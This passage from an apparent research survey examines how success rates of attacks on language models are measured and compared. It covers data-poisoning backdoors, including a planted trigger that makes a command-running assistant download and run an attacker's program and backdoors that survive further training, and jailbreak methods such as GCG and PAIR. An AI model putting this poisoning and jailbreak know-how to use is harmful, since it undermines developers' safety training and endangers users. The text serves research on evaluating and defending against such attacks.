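These main results are increases in perplexity, not success rates. Perplexity is low for text that a language model can predict easily and very high for random tokens. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculated the average rise in perplexity per token. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse at that level, and every model with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 prompts produced gibberish, so it can't be converted into a percentage and compared with a jailbreak's success rate.

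The team did measure success rates in smaller experiments. They trained a partly pretrained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. When the team put many of them in the same training batch, the attack required somewhat more poisoned examples to succeed, perhaps because the model then had fewer separate updates to learn from.

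Fine-tuning gave similar results. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same language switch, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted this curve to the results:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, the curve gives about 32 poisoned examples with *n* = 1,000 and 37 with *n* = 100,000. Both are lower than the counts the team measured, so the formula isn't reliable for predicting the number an attacker needs. It does illustrate how slowly that number grows with the dataset.

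The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, made a larger difference. When the team lowered it from the highest setting to the lowest, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. Poison counts are therefore comparable only between similar training procedures.

### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document study didn't test data theft or access to a model's memory, and that its largest model was much smaller than those of the leading companies. The result makes such attacks more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for them.

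Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch and turned them into assistants that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and an ordinary-looking kind of file path in the other. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

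| Parameters | File path as trigger (%) | Rare string as trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number and proportion of poisoned documents were the same for each size. Attack success still rose steeply with size. This may help explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack was nearly constant across model sizes. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also seem to learn more from each poisoned document.

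The experiment doesn't show how many documents this behaviour requires. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 250-document attack. The lowest rate the team tried, 0.0005%, is about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in that attack. At that rate the largest model's success rate was still above zero, a much weaker result than 92.7%.

The rates in the table are also best-of-32 rates, which Hu and colleagues chose because a deployed assistant would receive the trigger many times. A best-of-32 rate of 92.7% could come from a one-attempt rate anywhere between 2.9% and 92.7%. The paper gives the one-attempt rates in an appendix.

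Unpoisoned models never produced the harmful command, even with the trigger present. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the researchers removed the rare string from the test tasks. That figure is a share of individual responses, while the table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the command. Measured the second way, 0.06% could be as much as 1.9%, which is still well below the 10.5% for the rare string on the largest model.

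### When neither count nor rate predicts success

The October 2026 BenchDoor study shows that success can vary greatly even when the task, model and amount of poison are the same. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset that also raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to train on it. Wu's team tested five scenarios on three tasks and two small models. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations, and attack success rates ranged from 82.33% to 100% with poison rates of 2% to 10%.

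At lower poison rates the scenarios were much further apart. One task was to label tweets by sentiment, and the backdoor made the model label any text about AI negative. These were the results on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Where the poison enters | Poison rate | Poisoned training examples | Different source texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1% | 100 | 100 | At least 99% |
| Training set, with a rigged test set | 1% | 100 | 100 | At least 99% |
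| Test set, which the developer trains on directly | 2% | 200 | 50 | Below 8% |
| Test set, after rewording | 2% | 200 | 50 | Below 8% |
| Test set, after rewording and filtering | 2% | 200 | 50 | Below 8% |

The attack almost never succeeded in the last three scenarios, although they had twice as many poisoned examples. This is probably because the 200 poisoned examples came from only 50 texts (fourth column). The test set was smaller than the training set, so the developer had to repeat or reword its examples to get enough training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 50 texts were not varied enough for the model to recognise AI as their common subject. At a poison rate of 10%, all five scenarios had success rates above 99%.

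A second task, multiple-choice questions, partly supports this explanation. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoor succeeded 56.2% of the time when the developer repeated each poisoned question four times, and more than 92% of the time when a language model reworded each one four ways. But rewording didn't make the attack work on tweets. Wu's team ran each configuration only once, so the smaller gaps between scenarios may not be reproducible.

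The poison rate can also mislead, depending on which examples the denominator includes. In the third task, a poison rate of 2% means that 266 of the 13,300 training examples are poisoned. But 12,000 of the examples are general ones with no poison, and all 266 are among the 1,300 about sensitive topics, so about a fifth of the examples on those topics are poisoned.

Success rates also vary with the target of the attack and the type of trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attempt to bias models towards 30 public figures, with 10,000 training examples for each. The success rate rose for many of the figures, but by very different amounts, and tended to rise more for those the model already favoured. In *BackdoorVLM*, with about 1% of the data poisoned, attacks that tried to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse ordinary requests succeeded 100% of the time with text triggers and 0% with two of the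 image triggers.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other prompts without the instruction. It answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

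With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so extra training time doesn't explain the effect.

According to the team, a model needs a contrast to learn what the trigger does. If every example contains both the number task and the name, nothing shows which of them goes with answering in German. Training then tends to link German to the task, so the behaviour doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the name is the trigger.

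This conflicts less with Souly and colleagues' result than it seems to. In their Llama test, each dataset had equal numbers of poisoned examples and untriggered harmful requests with refusals, so the contrast was always present. Their result suggests that adding more clean data to such a mixture makes little difference, while Clarke and colleagues show what can happen when the contrast is missing. A researcher who tests poisoned examples without clean ones could wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

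The poison rate remains useful for measuring damage to the model's general ability. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on larger shares of poisoned text with no backdoor and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

increase ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where *ε* is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* were 0.5, for example, four times the poison rate would do twice the damage. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general may therefore have to think in percentages, even if one who wants a simple backdoor can think in documents.

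### Whether the backdoor lasts

Most models are trained further after the stage at which an attacker could poison them, so the success rate immediately after poisoning can overstate the danger. Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text after the language switch was working almost every time. Over at least 1,700 further steps, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In one version of the test, near-trigger accuracy dropped during poisoning but recovered quickly afterwards, so for a while clean training made the backdoor harder to detect without removing it.

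Training against the behaviour worked much better. The team trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% on GPT-3.5.

Hu and colleagues found that clean training barely reduced their backdoor's success rate. With the file path as the trigger, their largest model's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on sample conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They used far more poison than the other study, and their clean training did not directly oppose the planted behaviour. The two studies' persistence figures therefore come from different tests, and neither shows how long backdoors last in general.

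How well a backdoor survives further training is also hard to judge without its starting success rate. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned models trained to reason step by step. One attack's success rate fell from 81% to 80% after further training on clean data, and another's fell from 60% to 51% after two rounds of preference training. But the model in the second case also fell from 63.8% to 51.2% on a mathematics test over those two rounds, so the training may have weakened the backdoor partly by making the whole model worse.

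## When two success rates can be compared

Two jailbreak rates in the same column can measure different things, just as a backdoor rate and a jailbreak rate do. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the rates answer the same question. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

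### What a comparison claims

In their example, two jailbreaks score 0.65 and 0.40. Calling the first one better means claiming that it has a higher probability of success, but the tests only estimate the two probabilities.

To define such a probability, Chouldechova and colleagues specify three things:

- *s*, a criterion that says exactly which responses count as harmful
- *D*, a distribution that says which requests attackers make and how often
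- *C*, the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources

The attack success probability is then

*α* = probability that an attack under conditions *C* meets criterion *s*, for a request drawn from *D*

In a real test, the judge stands in for *s* and the test requests stand in for *D*.

An attack with a higher success probability *α* isn't necessarily better, because it may need the model's parameters or far more queries. Whether it is better depends on whether the attacker can meet those requirements.

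### Asking the same question

The medical comparison also shows what goes wrong when two rates measure different outcomes. Suppose a fifth of the surviving patients die each year, with or without a certain drug. Two-year survival is 0.8² = 64% and three-year survival is 0.8³ = 51%. If researchers reported two-year survival for the drug and three-year survival for the standard treatment, the useless drug would look 13 percentage points better. Recruiting more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not remove the difference, which comes entirely from the different follow-up periods.

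The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG is flawed because it sets a best-of-392 rate against a one-attempt rate. Two rates also can't be compared directly if one is a share of requests and the other a share of individual attempts, or if one team attacked a bare model and the other a product with filters.

### Measuring it accurately

A precise definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this definition without error, and the resulting rates would be comparable, but only as rates of mentioning hibiscus. Counting refusals is less absurd but has the same problem.

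Even with a sensible definition of success, the rate can be wrong if the test requests don't represent the harm in question or the judge makes mistakes. Confidence intervals account for neither problem, because they only show how much the rate might change with another sample of similar requests. A biased judge would be just as biased on that sample.

Using one judge for both attacks seems to solve part of this, and it does if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Subtracting one attack's judge-error formula from the other's gives

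reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

An imperfect judge can still rank attacks correctly. If it labels 80% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones as harmful, a true gap of 20 points between two success rates shrinks to 14, but the more successful attack still scores higher.

Unequal error rates can reverse the order. In this example the judge catches 90% of harmful responses to both attacks but makes more false positives on attack B:

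| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless responses it wrongly accepts | 5% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 47.5% | 54% |

The same thing can happen when one attack is used on two targets. Models differ in how they refuse and how much they write, and language-model judges can favour text from their own model. Attacks also change the kind of response a judge scores. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense suffixes may produce more of the hallucinated answers that common judges wrongly count as successes.

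A judge used for two attacks can also miss almost all of one attack's successes. Mei and colleagues measured a 0% success rate on every model for an attack based on persuasive prompts when they used a refusal word list, but up to 43%, even on GPT models, when they used another judge. Nguyen and colleagues also tested persuasive prompts, and measured an average of 62% with their word list. Both word lists follow the approach Zou's team used for AdvBench, so "refusal word list" in a judge column doesn't identify a single procedure.

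### Whether rankings survive

Wrong percentages may not matter to the many readers who only want to know which attack works better, as long as the order is right. Monteuuis and colleagues found some evidence that the order is more stable than the percentages. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered every success rate, but PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. The order also held across random seeds. They conclude that "qualitative attack rankings are safe" however many verdicts a study requires.

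That conclusion is too broad for a test with ten prompts and two versions of the same judge. Rerunning a judge reduces the effect of random variation in its verdicts, but the judge will probably repeat any systematic mistake.

Changing the judge disrupts comparisons between attacks much more. When the eight attacks in the study by Nguyen's team are ranked by their average success rates over three models, the word list and the StrongREJECT rubric give opposite orders for 20 of the 28 pairs and the same order for seven. The remaining pair is tied under the word list.

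Another way to test the objection is to compare two teams that ran the same attacks on the same models. Chu and colleagues provide one set of results. The other comes from Feiyue Xu and colleagues, whose 2026 review also has a title beginning with *SoK* and introduces a testbed called Security Cube. The two studies share four attacks and three targets:

| Attack | GPT-3.5, Chu (%) | GPT-3.5, Xu (%) | Llama 3 8B, Chu (%) | Llama 3 8B, Xu (%) | DeepSeek-V3, Chu (%) | DeepSeek-V3, Xu (%) |
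|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 100 | 95 | 88 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| GPTFUZZER | 85 | 92.5 | 31 | 23 | 79 | 88.5 |
| PAIR | 62 | 67.5 | 46 | 37 | 92 | 54 |
| DrAttack | 80 | 26.5 | 35 | 15.5 | 74 | 49.5 |

The success rates differ by up to 53.5 points, but the teams agree on which attack did better in 15 of the 18 pairs. Nine of those pairs include LAA, which came first every time. The teams agree on six of the other nine, which is not much better than chance, so the order of the attacks behind LAA was unreliable.

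The ranking of two attacks can also reverse within one team's work. Xu's team tested ReNeLLM, which nests a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task, and ActorBreaker, which spreads the attack over a conversation. With HarmBench requests, ReNeLLM succeeded 68.5% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini, compared with 53% for ActorBreaker. With a new set of requests that barely overlaps with HarmBench, ActorBreaker had the higher rate, 76% to 48%. The order also reversed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Something besides the requests may have changed, though, because the success rate of a third attack, LAA, on Qwen2.5-Max went from 0% to 74%.

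Rankings are therefore more reliable than percentages, but they may still change with a new judge or a new set of requests.

### What partly matched tests can show

One real harmful answer proves that a model can be jailbroken, whatever the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and say their argument doesn't apply to testing that only looks for examples of successful attacks. But a single success can't show which of two models is easier to jailbreak, because a persistent tester may eventually jailbreak both.

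Chouldechova and colleagues present their two conditions for comparing success rates as jointly sufficient, and neither requires the attacks to have identical set-ups. Requiring a full match would rule out nearly every comparison in a survey, because attacks need different access and work in different ways. Researchers could reasonably compare a white-box attack with a black-box one if they wanted to know what each achieves with the same amount of computation.

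Unequal tests can also support a conclusion if the attack with the lower success rate had the advantage. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of requests with one attempt and attack B on 40% with up to 50 attempts, on the same target and with the same requests and judge. More attempts can't lower a best-of-*K* rate, so A would reach at least 60% with 50 attempts and B would reach at most 40% with one. Apart from sampling error, A is therefore ahead whether both attacks get one attempt or 50. If A had been given 50 attempts and B only one, the rates wouldn't show which attack was better.

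Large gaps can survive uncertainty about the judge too. Suppose researchers know only that it catches between 70% and 100% of harmful responses and wrongly accepts at most 10% of the others, and that these rates may differ between targets. The correction for judge error gives these limits:

| Reported rates | Lowest true rate for the higher one | Highest true rate for the lower one | Is the order safe? |
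|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 78% | 29% | Yes |
| 60% and 46% | 56% | 66% | No |

Readers can use some imperfect comparisons if they know how the tests differed and whether each difference raises or lowers the success rate. Most summary tables omit this information.

### Shared testbeds

Several teams have tried to make comparisons fairer by running many attacks through the same set-up. The table lists the main examples, with the counts Hong's team gives in *SoK*.

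| Testbed | Targets | Attacks | Defences | Judges | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 32 | 18 | 1 | 1 | Requests, response length, judge | Helper models |
| JailbreakBench | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Requests, categories of attacker access | Helper models |
| JailbreakRadar | 9 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 160 questions, judge, limit of 50 changes to a prompt | Helper models, work per change |
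| PandaGuard | 49 | 19 | 12 | 4 | Requests, at least some target settings | Helper models |
| Security Cube | 10 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 200 requests, temperature of 0.1, judging procedure, limit of 20 turns | Helper models, each attack's original settings |

According to *SoK*, none of the other studies it compares requires every attack to use the same helper model. This is a large gap because ABJ's results changed substantially with the choice of helper.

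HarmBench fixes the length of responses because its developers found that success rates fell as targets wrote more. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors caused the drop. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, but it might confuse a classifier. Giving every target the same limit removes one difference between them but does not correct the judge.

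Papers that list "HarmBench" in a dataset column don't all use the same requests either. The full test set has 400, but Xu's team used 200, Schaeffer's team analysed results on 159 and Maple's team used 100.

Testing two attacks on the same requests may still not show clearly which is more successful. When Chao's team ran PAIR and GCG on Llama 2 with the 100 JailbreakBench requests, one attack had only two more successes than the other.

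PandaGuard varies the target, attack, defence and judge together, so researchers can check whether a ranking holds when the judge changes.

JailbreakRadar, the study by Chu and colleagues, shows how a fair set-up can still produce a misleading average. In its main table, PAIR averages 64% and GCG 57%, but these averages shouldn't be compared, because PAIR's covers nine targets and GCG's covers only the five open models. On those five, PAIR averages 53%, and GCG is ahead on four. GCG's four-point lead isn't firm evidence that it is better, since the margin of error would be about five points even if all 800 results for each attack were independent.

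The limit of 50 changes also allows different amounts of work for different attacks. Each PAIR change calls a helper model, GCG instead gets 500 of its own steps, and a fixed template makes no changes. Chu's team chose these limits to make the attacks roughly comparable in efficiency, but the choice involved judgement.

Security Cube runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, so the attacks use very different numbers of tokens. On Llama 3, LAA used about 444,000 tokens on average and had a 97% success rate, while a fixed template that presents the request as code used about 890 tokens and had a 57.5% success rate. LAA is the better choice for an attacker who doesn't care about token use, but the test doesn't show which attack would succeed more often with the same number of tokens.

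No attack led on every target. LAA succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models and never on three. To show this kind of unevenness, Xu's team calculates a concentration index:

index = sum over targets of (rate on that target / sum of all rates)²

With ten targets, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10, and an attack that works on only one target scores 1. LAA scores 0.16, about the same as an attack that works equally well on six targets and fails on the other four.

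Another of the team's measures, stability, is less helpful for ranking attacks. It uses the standard deviation of repeated results, so an attack that always fails looks as stable as one that always succeeds. DrAttack scores well on stability despite an average success rate of only 26%.

Security Cube's judging is more careful than most. GPT-4o scores each response, Llama Guard gives a second verdict, and people settle disagreements between them, so a mistake that both judges make isn't caught. The paper is also inconsistent about what the judge sees. In its definition of a jailbreak, the judge sees the original request, but in its formula for the success rate, the judge sees the attack prompt. For ABJ, the choice between the two changed the success rate based on HarmBench's verdicts by more than 70 points.

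Success rates can differ even within one paper. Xu's team reports that AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench requests 18.5% of the time in one table and 37% in another. The team may have run the test twice, but a reader who copied either number into a survey would have no way to know whether it did.

Testbeds are much better at ensuring that success rates measure the same thing than at ensuring that the measurements are accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising the whole experiment isn't enough if the judge's errors vary by target or attack. They recommend that researchers measure the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack.

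### Repairing two rows of a survey table

The GCG and PAIR rows in Wang and colleagues' table omit the exact target versions, number of requests, judge, attempts, attack settings, test dates and success rates. The first two columns below give most of these details from the original papers for Llama-2-7B, the only target with the same name and size in both. The last two columns come from the later test by Nguyen and colleagues.

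| Field | GCG, Zou (original) | PAIR, Chao (original) | GCG, Nguyen | PAIR, Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 2023 | 2023, revised 2024 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Access | White-box | Black-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Requests | 100 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench | Same 50 |
| Judge | "Reasonable attempt" to comply, with human judgement in some cases | Llama Guard | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT rubric, cut-off 0.5 | Same |
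| Target responses | One final response | Up to 90 | One final response | Up to nine |
| Attack settings | 500 steps, 512 candidates each | 30 searches of up to three attempts, mostly with Mixtral as helper | 250 steps, 512 candidates each | Three searches of up to three attempts, with Vicuna-13B as helper |
| Success rate on Llama 2 | 56% | 4% | 18% | 8% |

A complete row would also need the target's system prompt and sampling settings. Nguyen's team ran Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8.

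The original papers don't show that GCG is 14 times as effective as PAIR, because they used different requests and judges. Those differences matter. When Chao's team ran both attacks, GCG was far ahead on AdvBench requests and slightly behind on JailbreakBench requests. PAIR also had more attempts in the original papers, which would strengthen the case for GCG if everything else matched.

The other targets are no easier to compare. The Vicuna models had 7 billion parameters in one paper and 13 billion in the other. GCG was a transfer attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the papers used different versions of GPT-3.5.

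The original rows do support a comparison between targets, because each paper used the same requests and judge for Vicuna and Llama 2. On Vicuna, the success rate was 99% for GCG and 88% for PAIR, both far higher than on Llama 2. These gaps are too large for ordinary judge errors to explain easily, so Vicuna was easier to jailbreak than Llama 2 with these two attacks.

The rows from Nguyen's team allow a direct comparison of GCG and PAIR because the target, requests and judge all match. Out of 50 requests, GCG succeeded on nine and PAIR on four, but this ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. PAIR scores higher than GCG when the team's word list is used to judge success instead. PAIR seems to be better at avoiding refusal phrases on Llama 2, but that didn't lead to more useful harmful answers.

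Chu's team also found a higher success rate for GCG on Llama 2, by eight points, with a margin of error of about 11. GCG scored higher in both matched tests, but neither settles which attack is more effective. GCG also needs the model's parameters, so even a clear lead wouldn't make it the greater threat to a chatbot whose developer keeps them private.

### What a summary table should include

A table that reports success rates should give readers these fields:

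- the attacker's access to the target and to any source model
- the target's exact version, system prompt, sampling settings and filters, with the test date
- the name and number of the test requests, and the clean success rate
- what counts as one case in the denominator
- the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, what it sees, and its error rates for that target and attack
- the number of responses per request and the rule for choosing among them
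- the attack's settings, helper model and total queries or computing cost
- the success rate with a confidence interval, and the paper or re-run it comes from
- for poisoning, the poison count and rate, clean performance, and the success rate without the trigger
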